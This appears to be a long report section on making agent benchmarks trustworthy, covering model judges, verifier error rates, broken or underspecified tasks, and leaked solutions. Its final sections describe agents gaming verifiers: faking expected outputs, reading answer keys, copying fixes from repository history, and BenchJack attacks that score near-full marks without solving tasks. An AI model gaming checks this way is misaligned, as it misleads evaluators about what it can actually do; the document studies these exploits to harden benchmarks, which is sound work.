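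Rubrics are lists of criteria in ordinary language, which a model acting as judge applies to the agent's work. They can assess a report, a design or the persuasiveness of a slide deck, where no program can. But the judge is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues tested the one behind MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 500 tool-use tasks. On 72 tasks it changed its verdict when it scored the same answer twice, and on 47 it rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer. Its prompt set a tolerance of 5% for numbers, yet it failed values 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values 6% off on 40. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that judges comparing two pieces of code can change their choice when the order is reversed. Judges may also favour work from their own model family. Rubrics written by a model add further errors. Most of the generated criteria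 in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) were useful, but some demanded too much, repeated one another or did not match the tests.

Long, open-ended projects are the hardest to grade, because their specifications leave most details to the agent and no test suite written in advance can cover every acceptable result. The Qwen Team used a grading agent that inspects the finished codebase over several rounds and compares it with the specification. Training data filtered by this grading agent worked better than a random sample, but that is weak evidence that its individual verdicts are reliable enough to decide an evaluation. It is better to use programs to grade whatever they can check, use a judge for the rest, and report the judge's scores separately.

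### Partial credit

Under pass-or-fail grading, an agent that goes wrong in the last hour of a forty-hour task gets the same zero as one that never started. Zeng and colleagues grade each step of a task but count the task as solved only if every step passes. By that rule, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks were solved by no model. The tasks average just over eight steps, so if the steps were independent, a model that passed 82% of them would solve about 18.5% of tasks. Step scores can therefore show progress on tasks that every model still fails.

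Partial credit can also reward useless work. A cryptographic routine that runs fast but returns the wrong output has no value, so on optimisation steps Zeng and colleagues multiply a 0-or-1 mark for correctness by a 0-or-1 mark for speed instead of averaging the two. A weaker scheme might give an agent points for whatever was easy, or for conditions that already held before it started. Builders who award partial credit should first check that the untouched environment scores zero.

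Requiring every step to pass also makes false rejects accumulate. If each step's verifier independently rejects 2% of correct work, an agent that does everything right will still fail 15% of eight-step tasks and 26% of fifteen-step tasks.

### How verifier errors distort a pass rate

Let *p* be the true pass rate, the share of runs that really succeed. Let *a* be the false accept rate, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier passes, and *b* the false reject rate, the share of right solutions that it fails. Then

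$$\text{observed pass rate} = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

Suppose an agent truly succeeds 10% of the time and the verifier errs 10% of the time in each direction, so that *p* = *a* = *b* = 0.10. In 100 runs, the agent produces 10 right solutions and 90 wrong ones, and the verifier passes 9 of each. The observed success rate is 0.18, nearly double the true rate, and half of the passes are false.

The same verifier does much less harm on easy tasks. At a true rate of 90%, the observed rate is 82%, and only about one pass in eighty is false. At a true rate of 1%, the observed rate is almost 11%, and more than nine passes in ten are false. False accepts matter most on hard tasks because those tasks produce many wrong solutions that the verifier could accept. In the 10% case, cutting the false-accept rate *a* to 0.01 lowers the observed rate to 9.9%, close to the true rate. Cutting the false-reject rate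 *b* to 0.01 instead raises the observed rate to 18.9%, slightly further from the true rate than before.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this relation for model judges, though it holds for any verifier with a yes-or-no verdict. The observed rate is too high whenever *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*) and too low whenever it is above. If the error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate:

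$$p = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} - a}{1 - a - b}$$

Estimating *a* and *b* requires people to grade a sample of solutions that the verifier has also graded. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with *a* at 0.3, *b* at 0.1 and an observed rate of 0.3, it takes about 200 such solutions to make the confidence interval for *p* narrower than 0.1. Grading that many is affordable for short answers, but it could cost more than the rest of the evaluation when each solution is a week's worth of software.

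*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when a judge barely separates right from wrong, because the denominator approaches zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring agents that handled real transactions had a recall of only about 0.2 for known patterns of failure. When such a judge reports no failures, nobody can put a limit on how many there were. Reusing one set of error rates for several agents also assumes that the verifier is equally accurate on all of them, but a stronger agent may make subtler mistakes that the verifier misses more often.

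### How well models write verifiers

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable model-written verifiers are. Yin and colleagues gave each model a task's instruction and environment, as a solver would receive them, and asked for a program that returns pass or fail. The model could explore the environment and test its draft on solutions it wrote, but it could not see the reference solution or the official verifier. The researchers then ran the finished program on hidden solutions whose correctness they knew.

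Yin and colleagues used 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks, with 4,993 hidden solutions. The correct solutions were the 222 reference solutions and 1,344 variants, some with only cosmetic changes and others that took a different approach. The incorrect ones were 2,629 ordinary errors, such as unfinished work and near misses, and 798 deliberate attempts to fool the verifier. To make sure their labels were sound, they first audited the official verifiers with six checks and removed 45 of the original 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. They removed 35 of those 37 because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

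All 19 models were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, rejecting 79% to 96% of the wrong solutions and accepting 21% to 70% of the right ones. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of right solutions accepted, then the percentage of wrong ones rejected. Tool-call tasks require only the correct function calls, success on state tasks depends on what the agent did to its environment, and code tasks require repairing a software project.

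| Model writing the verifier | Tool calls | State | Code | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.8 / 90.2 | 31.0 / 98.1 | 78.3 / 97.5 | 67.4 / 94.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.1 / 75.9 | 41.2 / 93.3 | 63.4 / 95.6 | 67.7 / 86.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.2 / 80.6 | 38.6 / 77.9 | 79.5 / 97.5 | 70.2 / 83.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.5 / 98.7 | 23.0 / 93.1 | 54.5 / 95.6 | 56.8 / 96.0 |
| Mean of all 19 models | 79.2 / 85.8 | 27.7 / 85.2 | 40.2 / 90.6 | 52.4 / 86.6 |

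No model's verifiers accepted even half of the right solutions on state tasks, the type that most resembles the office and desktop work in many generated suites. Results also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of all in Anthropic's Claude Code, where its verifiers accepted 75.8% of right solutions and rejected 90.4% of wrong ones. OpenAI's models, however, did worse in OpenAI's Codex than in the common harness.

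GPT-6 Astra's overall figures correspond to a false accept rate of about 5% and a false reject rate of about 33%. For an agent with a true pass rate of 10%, the formula gives an observed rate of 11.6%. This is close to the true rate only because the false accepts and false rejects nearly cancel, and about 42% of the observed passes would be false. Real agents make a different mixture of mistakes from the prepared ones, so these figures are only a rough guide.

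In the records of nine models, 88–96% of false rejects came from verifiers that failed every solution to their task, right or wrong. In a separate batch of 222 verifiers from GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 did the same, depending on the settings. The false reject rate was therefore close to 100% on about a third of the tasks and close to zero on the rest, and a perfect agent could score at most about two thirds on a suite graded by this batch. Verifiers that fail everything also make resistance to cheating look better than it is, because they reject cheating solutions along with all the others. They are easy to catch by running the reference solution, which they also fail.

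Self-testing should have exposed many of these faults, so Yin and colleagues read the records of 16 faulty verifiers to find out why it hadn't. In eight cases the agent's tests had passed, but its test solutions shared the verifier's mistaken assumption. One verifier, for a repair to the web framework Django, rejected any patch that changed an `__init__.py` file, although the task allowed such changes and the reference repair was in such a file. The agent had tested the verifier only on a patch to a different file. In the other eight cases, no correct solution had ever passed the agent's tests, but the agent submitted the verifier anyway. One of these verifiers miscounted a customer's office items because its list of office words did not include headphones.

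Self-testing found programming bugs in the verifier, such as badly formatted patches and environments that the agent had forgotten to reset, but it rarely revealed a misunderstanding of the task. Setting GPT-6 Astra to reason harder barely changed the overall result. In one harness, it used up its 20 permitted executions on 77 of the 127 state and code tasks, up from 4 tasks at the lower setting. On 30 of the 32 customer-service tasks, it ran out of executions before writing a verifier.

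### Veritas

Zhang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on VerifierBench, tried to prevent such faults by giving the model better guidance. Their system, Veritas, adds three things to OpenCode, an ordinary coding harness. The first is an evidence header, which lists what information the verifier will have when it runs and includes an instruction to trust the final state over the agent's own account wherever the state is enough to decide. The second is a searchable library of 19,603 rules covering requirements that task descriptions often omit, such as an airline's baggage policy. The third is a set of nine authoring principles, one of which is to use the weakest comparison that still separates right solutions from wrong ones.

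The model explores the task's starting environment and writes the verifier without seeing the reference solution. An automatic probe then runs the verifier. If the verifier crashes or passes a plainly wrong solution, such as the untouched environment, the model gets one chance to repair it. The repaired version replaces the original only if it passes the probe.

The main comparison pitted Veritas against seven plain harnesses, OpenCode among them. All used the same model, GLM-5.2, with the same task files and the same probe. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each harness's verifiers agreed with official verdicts that they had checked beforehand, using Cohen's kappa:

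$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A missing verdict counted as an error.

| Benchmark | Plain OpenCode | Best of the seven plain harnesses | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
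| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas led on all four benchmarks, including the last two, which were not used in its design. But each configuration ran only once, and two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, which is more than Veritas's lead over Claude Code on that benchmark. Its 0.224 improvement over plain OpenCode on the same benchmark is more convincing. With other models, Veritas beat the vendor's own harness on every benchmark for Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lost to Codex on all three benchmarks that had usable results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

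The principles contributed the most. When Zhang and colleagues removed them and kept the header and the library, agreement on τ²-bench fell to 0.250, well below plain OpenCode's. The model used the extra information to write more checks, and those checks rejected correct work.

A task from TB-Science gives an example of a good check. The agent has to write a program that locates damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals, and the starting environment contains a placeholder program that always returns the plate's centre. Plain OpenCode's verifier checked only that the answer was a valid position, so the placeholder passed. Veritas's verifier simulated damage at three chosen points and tested whether the program could find them, which the placeholder could not do.

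Even with all this help, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. No builder could use them unchecked.

### Testing a verifier before using it

The builder of a finished task has a reference solution, which the models in both studies lacked. Running the verifier on that solution catches a verifier that rejects every solution, but not one that accepts only the reference, so the builder needs to run other tests too.

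A useful first step is to check outcomes rather than methods. Zeng and colleagues test behaviour only through an interface described in the instruction, such as a command line, a network protocol or a file format. They inspect the source code only to enforce rules stated in the instruction, such as which programming language to use. The shop's verifier should likewise check that every order is still present with the right price and currency, regardless of how the agent moved them.

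The builder should then trace every condition in the verifier back to the instruction. If the verifier looks for a table called `orders_v2`, or expects dates in a particular format, the instruction must specify that name or format. If it doesn't, the builder should add it or relax the check. A second person should do this, because an author easily reads unstated assumptions into the text. In Multi-step SWE, experienced engineers reviewed every task twice, and in the final round they compared each instruction with its verifier.

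Next, the verifier must accept several correct solutions that differ wherever the instruction leaves a choice. For the shop, one solution might keep the old order numbers in a separate column, and another might store prices in pence instead of pounds. People or models that haven't read the verifier should write these solutions, so that they don't repeat its assumptions.

The verifier must fail an untouched environment, and also one in which the agent has only written a message claiming success. A builder can make wrong solutions that are harder to catch by removing one part of the reference solution at a time. Zhang and colleagues did this with DeepSWE, whose hand-written verifiers they considered the strongest of those they examined. On 36 of 106 tasks, the verifier gave full marks to a solution with a part missing. On 33 tasks in τ²-bench, the official verifiers caught on average only 53%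 of the solutions that omitted a step or had one value slightly wrong.

A person has to review each surprising pass, because some omissions are harmless. Of 44 altered solutions that Terminal-Bench's official tests accepted, 34 still met every requirement. The prepared solutions need testing as well. If the builder deletes a check from the verifier and no verdict changes, either the check is redundant or the prepared solutions don't include a wrong one that the check would catch. Repeating all the runs from a freshly reset environment reveals verdicts that vary by chance.

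Testing a verifier on a handful of wrong solutions cannot show that false accepts are rare. If it rejects all ten wrong solutions in a random sample, its true false accept rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 rejections with no false accepts, pooled across a suite. Wrong solutions prepared for testing are also not a random sample of what agents do, especially when agents search for shortcuts.

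The builder should therefore also read real runs once they exist, starting with the passes. Hard tasks produce few passes, and any false accepts will be among them. In the example with a 10% true pass rate, 200 runs would yield about 36 passes, about 18 of them false. A smaller sample of the failures is enough, unless the suite is meant to show that an agent cannot do something dangerous. In that case, the builder should read the failures as carefully as the passes.

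## Finding tasks that are broken or unfairly specified

A task with a careful verifier can still be impossible, or so poorly specified that an agent follows the instruction and fails anyway. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) suggest telling unfair tasks from hard ones by imagining that five experienced developers in the relevant field receive only the instruction. The task is fair if they would understand the job but find it difficult, and faulty if most of them could not reliably work out what the tests will accept.

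### How tasks break

Some tasks lack something the agent needs. For example, an instruction may tell the agent to read a project's history with Git, the usual program for tracking changes to code, in a container where Git isn't installed. Other tasks contradict themselves. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes one from SWE-bench Pro, a widely used collection of 731 public programming tasks. The instruction says that a function will receive one type of object, but the hidden test gives it another.

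Unstated requirements are harder for a task's author to notice, because the author already knows them. In another SWE-bench Pro task, the agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, two agents used its folder name, `Sample.app`. The hidden test required `Sample`, because the original programmer's code removed the `.app` ending, but the instruction never mentioned this. A task in Terminal-Bench 2 requires an emulated copy of Windows 3.11 that accepts key presses from a program. The instruction doesn't specify the type of connection, but the test tries only one file path, `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`.

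A task's data can also be inconsistent. For example, a product may have one price in a shop's catalogue and another on its own page, when the agent must stay under a budget. An environment may also not reset properly. In SWE-bench Pro, compiled files left over from an agent's work sometimes made the verifier test the old code instead of the agent's repair. Tasks that depend on external resources can fail long after their release. In one Terminal-Bench 2 task, even the reference solution stopped working after a public protein database changed how it reported certain molecules.

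### Defects in 500 generated websites

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how common such faults are in environments that come straight from a model. They generated 500 small websites for shops, banks, social networks, schools, healthcare and government services, each with 15 to 30 pages, a database and about 14 tasks (6,842 tasks in total). The websites had an average of 12.4 defects each, of which 4.9 blocked a task.

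The study sorts defects into four types. Structural defects are navigation faults, such as a checkout link that leads nowhere. Semantic defects are invalid content, such as a price that reads "TBD". Consistency defects are contradictions between pages. Feasibility defects make a task impossible to finish, such as an "Add to cart" button that cannot be clicked.

Semantic and structural defects were the most common. Feasibility defects were rarer but blocked tasks most often, though this is partly true by definition, and the study also gave feasibility priority whenever several defects could explain a blockage. In a separate, more informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues put individual kinds of defect back into repaired websites and trained a small agent on each version. Missing submit buttons, inaccessible forms and impossible success conditions did the most damage, while many semantic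 defects did little. The number of defects in an environment is therefore a poor guide to how many of its tasks work.

A program checked whether each task was possible by trying every available action from the starting page, then every action from each resulting state, up to a fixed number of steps. It found a way to complete only 48.6% of the tasks. People completed 36.9% of the tasks they attempted on the unrepaired websites.

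One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The pages looked plausible, but the site had no working route to the cart. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page display but added nothing to the stored cart. The verifier checked for an order marked as placed, but no button on the site could mark an order that way. Each fault would be easy to miss when reviewing pages one at a time.

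The repair process first uses ordinary code to check that links have targets, every page is reachable and the database fields exist. Four copies of GPT-4, now an old model, then look for structural, semantic, consistency and feasibility defects. When one of them reports a defect that could cause others, the system has the relevant checker re-examine the affected pages. It fixes defects in order of dependency, so it restores a missing page before correcting the price on it. Each repair changes only the part named in the report, and the system then rechecks the surrounding pages and tasks.

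After three rounds, 90.7% of tasks could be completed, and by the end 94.8% could, compared with 53.2% when only the checks in ordinary code were used. The average website still had 3.3 defects, 0.7 of which blocked a task.

The repair process is scored by the same kind of search it uses, so it could have learned to satisfy the search without making the tasks usable. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a second search program, which found routes for 92.9% of tasks in a sample. They also replayed 240 tasks by hand and could complete 91.7%. Although they did the replay themselves, both figures are close enough to the original score to suggest that most of the improvement is real.

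The repaired websites were meant for training. For evaluation, an 8% failure rate is high, particularly since these are short tasks on simple sites.

### Defects in benchmarks that people built

Published benchmarks, most of them built largely by people, also have many faulty tasks. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It read each task's instruction, environment files and grading material but did not run anything. It reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. A major issue is one that expertise cannot overcome, such as a missing requirement or a test that is much too narrow or too broad. The rate of major issues was 14.1% for coding, 20.6% for agent and tool-use tasks, and 42.2% for safety and alignment. Many of the benchmarks consist of single questions, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how often long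 tasks are faulty.

Two audits by OpenAI looked more closely at programming. SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that users reported in real software projects, and grades an agent's fix with the tests written for the original fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks from which human reviewers had already removed those with unclear instructions or unfair tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited the 27.6% of these tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. Even if every task outside the audit was sound, that is about 16% of the whole benchmark.

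OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation that July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the faults arose because the tasks came from real projects. A project's tests only had to suit its own developers, and they can be too strict, too vague or misleading for anyone else.

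Some of the 30% of tasks estimated to be broken must still be passable. The pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and no model could have passed more than 70% if 30% of the tasks had rejected every correct solution. Agents may pass broken tasks because the tests are too weak, because they guess the unstated requirement, or because the models have memorized the original repair or copy it.

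Dan and colleagues then went through all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, a total of 480 (66%). The table counts each task once, under the defect its main change addressed.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something that the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
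| The tests miss part of the work or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading setup or container decides the score | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

On 223 of the repaired tasks, only the grading files changed. Many of these repairs stopped the verifier from running a project's entire test suite, which could run out of memory or time. Such a fault may spoil only some runs. Excluding those 223 tasks and the 21 in the last row leaves 236, or 32%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

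### Why the rates are not comparable

SWE-bench Pro shows how far a defect rate depends on the method, because several audits covered the same 731 tasks.

| Audit of SWE-bench Pro | What it counted | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, reading files only | Major issues | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues, reading files only | Major or minor issues | 31% |
| OpenAI | Broken tasks | About 30% |
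| Dan and colleagues, an early automated audit | Tasks flagged for engineers to revise | 53% |
| Dan and colleagues, after all reviews | Tasks repaired or discarded | 66% |

The gap between the 51.4% of generated web tasks that had no route to success and the 25.7% major-issue rate doesn't show that models build tasks twice as badly as people. The web study examined raw output, whereas the published benchmarks had at least passed their authors' own checks. Its search also counts a task as passing if any sequence of actions satisfies the verifier, even if no reader of the instruction could guess that sequence. The search may also miss a solution that is longer than its limit. A fair comparison would require putting raw tasks by people and by models through the same audit, which none of these studies did.

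### How reliable the auditing models are

In the web study, people labelled 1,286 defects in 80 raw websites. The repair system's checkers found 87.2% of them, and 91.5% of the defects they reported were real. The ordinary code checks were right 96.1% of the time but found only 39.4% of the defects, since code cannot easily test whether a workflow makes sense.

Audits of more varied benchmarks are less accurate. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major issues that Wang and colleagues had found by reading files. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. To see what the auditor missed, the researchers used Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had independently proposed fixes for 21 such faults. A model that could also read the records of agents' runs found 14 of these faults and came close on three more. One fault it missed was a test that required a particular build tool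 and rejected valid work done with another.

Run records help auditors because some faults appear only when a capable agent does something reasonable and the tests reject it. Across eight benchmarks, the share of tasks with major issues was 8.5 percentage points higher when the auditor had these records. Reading the files alone caught about half of the major issues found with the records. Dan and colleagues saw the same pattern in their final round of audits. A model that read the files flagged 161 tasks, and a model that read failed runs flagged 54, of which 39 were new.

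Engineers then checked all 200 flagged tasks and rejected the complaint on 45 of them. More than half of the rejected complaints were that the instruction gave away the solution. A model's audit is therefore a good way to choose which tasks people should check, but deleting every flagged task would remove many sound ones and leave some broken ones. For the same reason, the true share of faulty tasks across the 168 benchmarks could be above or below 25.7%.

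### Why unsolved tasks are so often broken

Evaluators who want tasks that current models cannot do can generate many candidates and keep the ones that strong models fail. This raises the proportion of broken tasks, because models fail nearly all tasks that are impossible or whose graders reject correct work.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are broken and 90 are sound but too hard for any current model. Models solve the other 810. A builder who keeps only the unsolved tasks has 190, of which 100 are broken. Filtering has raised the share of broken tasks from 10% to 53%. In general, if *b* is the share of all candidates that are broken and *h* is the share of sound tasks that no model solves,

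$$\text{broken share of unsolved tasks} = \frac{b}{b + (1-b)h}$$

The problem gets worse as models improve. If the next model solves 60 of the 90 hard tasks, 130 tasks remain unsolved and 77% of them are broken. Even if better generation cut the failure rate to the 8% that remained in the repaired websites, nearly half of the unsolved tasks would be broken with *h* still at 10%. To bring that share down to 5%, the builder could allow at most about five broken tasks per 1,000 candidates.

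The formula assumes that broken tasks always fail. Tasks whose tests are too weak behave in the opposite way and collect among the passes.

Evidence from real benchmarks fits the calculation. OpenAI found its 59.4% defect rate among tasks that models often failed. Dan and colleagues examined 27 SWE-bench Pro tasks with repaired instructions. Before the repair, every agent configuration had failed 18 of them, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. On the full repaired set of 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 99.4%, and each task was solved by at least one system. Some of the rise from earlier scores comes from stronger models, and memory of public code may have helped, but much of SWE-bench Pro's apparent room for improvement came from its faults.

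Broken tasks do the most harm when they are among the longest, because time-horizon estimates depend on those tasks and there are few of them. Evaluators can't simply discard every unsolved task, because that would leave only tasks that current models can already solve.

### An order for the checks

Builders can avoid both mistakes by running cheap checks on every task and saving expert attention for the tasks where it is most useful.

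Static review comes first. A program can confirm that every file, link, command and database field named in the task exists. A model can then compare the instruction with the verifier and the reference solution, and apply the test of the five developers. When an instruction left out behaviour that a hidden test checks, Dan and colleagues added that behaviour to the instruction without describing how the reference solution achieves it. When the tests were at fault, they usually discarded the task, because loosening a test to match an instruction changes what the task measures.

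Next, the builder should replay the reference solution in a fresh copy of the environment, with the same network access, memory and time limit that agents will have. Running the replay twice, with a full reset in between, can expose leftover state. Repeating it every few months catches tasks broken by changes outside them. Replay proves that some solution passes, but it cannot reveal an unstated requirement, like the one in the `Sample.app` task, because the reference solution already meets it.

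The third step is to have several unrelated models attempt each task several times. One genuine success shows that the task is possible and that the instruction is sufficient for at least one model. Failures are much weaker evidence that a task is broken. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five attempts in a row, and that chance only drops below 5% after 14 attempts. Fourteen attempts at a week-long task may cost too much, so some sound tasks will remain unsolved.

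The builder should then read the failed runs. A model can do the first reading if it has the agent's record, the finished work, the verifier's output and the tests, and it should state whether the agent or the task is at fault. When two unrelated agents make the same reasonable choice and fail the same check, the instruction probably left that choice open. When they fail in different places or give up halfway, the task is more likely to be just hard. Failures that occur before the agent has done real work usually indicate a problem with the environment.

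Human review comes last and should concentrate on the tasks that nobody has solved, which in the example above means 190 tasks instead of 1,000. The reviewer should read the instruction before seeing the tests or the reference solution, and write down what would count as success. Dan and colleagues also tested the instructions they repaired. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, attempted the task from the new text, and they accepted the repair only if the result passed the hidden tests.

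Having a second engineer complete a forty-hour task would take a week of skilled labour. A quicker substitute is for the engineer to plan the work, list every choice the instruction leaves open, and check whether the verifier accepts each reasonable option. An unsolved task belongs in the suite if its reference solution passes and this review finds nothing an agent would have to guess. If the reviewers can't decide, the builder should leave the task out of the score, because a doubtful task that no model solves lowers every result by the same amount and doesn't help show which model is better.

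## Finding shortcuts and leaked solutions

Broken tasks make agents look worse than they are, while shortcuts, leaked solutions and contamination make them look better. Builders have to treat each of these last three faults separately. A shortcut lets an agent satisfy the verifier without doing the task. If the shop's verifier only counts the orders in the new database, an agent can pass by inserting the right number of blank ones. A leaked solution is an answer the agent can read during the run, such as a copy of the migration script left in the container. Contamination occurs when the task or its solution was in the model's training data. A stricter verifier would reject the blank orders, but it wouldn't help with leaks or contamination, because a migration copied from the script or reproduced from training data would be correct.

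### How generation produces these faults

Verifiers often check for something that usually accompanies good work instead of checking the work itself. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) describes a task that asked for a script to identify failing disks from their diagnostic readings. The sample disks had names such as `healthy_ssd` and `failing_hdd`, and an agent passed by using the names and ignoring the readings. A generator can easily leak the answer this way, because the answer is already set when it creates the data.

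A generator that has worked out how to do a task may write the method into the instruction, which leaks the solution. Two pipelines for terminal tasks, *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), tell the generator not to reveal the approach. Models don't always comply, so someone still has to compare the instruction with the solution. An overly cautious generator makes the opposite mistake and leaves a requirement unstated. To avoid both mistakes, *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) requires the instruction to give every name that a check relies on and to leave out the fixes for the problems the agent will meet. The shop's instruction would therefore name the new database but not explain how to handle the second currency.

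An environment can also contain the solution to its own task. A software project's stored history may include the repair that the agent is supposed to write. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the model IQuest-Coder-V1, which copied roughly a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from such histories. A pipeline that creates tasks by damaging a working system has the same problem if an undamaged copy survives in a backup. An agent with internet access may also find the solution during the run, which the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls search-time contamination. Blocking the network prevents this, but it does not stop the model from using solutions it learned in training.

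Contamination is likely whenever a generator follows a public source closely. *DatalogBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write programs in the logic language Datalog, takes all its tasks from public code. Its contamination scan cannot rule out that a model has memorized a program's structure under different names. A generator given no source can still reproduce a well-known problem, since it was trained on much the same public text as the solver.

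Comparing texts finds the closest copies. *CalibForge* (2026), a pipeline for training tasks, removes candidates that resemble existing benchmarks, and test builders can make the same comparison with public tasks. It drops any candidate whose instruction shares 14 consecutive tokens with a benchmark's. It then breaks each text into overlapping sequences of five tokens and measures the overlap between the two sets, *A* and *B*:

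$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

CalibForge's main overlap thresholds are 0.30 for instructions and 0.45 for verifier code. Two instructions with 100 distinct sequences each would need to share 47 of them to exceed 0.30, so a thorough paraphrase would score far lower. CalibForge therefore also checks for shared output paths and overlapping test functions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark problems by meaning as well as by matching text.

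### An audit of 1,860 terminal tasks

To measure how common shortcuts are, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the verifiers of 1,860 command-line tasks from five collections without solving the tasks. The models saw each task's instruction but not the verifier's code. A judging model read the 4,848 runs that passed and classed 3,632 of them (75%) as cheating. The cheating runs exposed 409 exploitable tasks, 22% of the total.

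Of those tasks, 238 came from SETA, a synthetic collection, and 171 from Terminal-Bench and related collections. Based on the collection sizes in *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), that is 17.3% of SETA and 35.3% of the Terminal-Bench family. This difference is not enough to conclude that generated tasks are safer, because the count for the Terminal-Bench family is uncertain. *Terminal Wrench* and an earlier paper by much the same team, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), report the same 3,632 cheating runs, but one counts only about half as many exploitable tasks in that family as the other.

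| Source of the count | SETA (1,376 tasks) | Terminal-Bench family (484 tasks) | All 1,860 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 238 (17.3%) | 85 (17.6%) | 323 (17.4%) |
| Bercovich and colleagues | 241 (17.5%) | 90 (18.6%) | 331 (17.8%) |
| Zeng, Zhong and colleagues | 238 (17.3%) | 171 (35.3%) | 409 (22.0%) |

About one in six SETA tasks is exploitable in both papers, but the figure for the other group differs between them. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the count is 13 of 89 tasks in the earlier paper and 47 in the later one. By the lower counts, the two groups are about equally exploitable.

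People checked the first 49 tasks in which the judge had found cheating and agreed with it every time. If those tasks had been a random sample, the share of such tasks wrongly called exploitable would be below about 6%, at 95% confidence. The check could not reveal cheating that the judge had missed. The audit measured how much cheating a task permits when a model is trying to cheat. Agents that are asked to solve the task may cheat much less.

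Bercovich and colleagues sorted the cheating runs into overlapping categories. In 62% of them, the agent's work passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 29%, the agent made up the expected output, and in 15% it read the verifier or an answer key. Many tasks had several independent weaknesses. In a SETA task about configuring a virtual display, agents passed by faking any one of three components, so fixing one check would have left two ways to cheat.

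### BenchJack and flaws in shared grading code

BenchJack, an auditing system by Wang, Li and colleagues, gives a coding agent a benchmark's full source code. The agent maps the points where anything the tested model controls reaches the grading process, searches for flaws, and builds an attack. The attack must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to the tested model.

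BenchJack looks for eight classes of flaw in benchmarks. The agent may share an environment with the verifier or have permissions it doesn't need. The grading program may execute something the agent wrote or accept results the agent could have altered. The verifier may match text too loosely or have gaps in its scoring logic. The agent may also be able to access the answers or use text to manipulate a judging model.

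BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks and built a working attack on every benchmark. On nine, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, the attack scored nearly full marks without solving any task. These rates are far higher than those in the terminal audit because most flaws affected either one task or all of them, and one flaw in shared grading code exposes the whole benchmark. A generator that uses one grading template for thousands of tasks runs the same risk.

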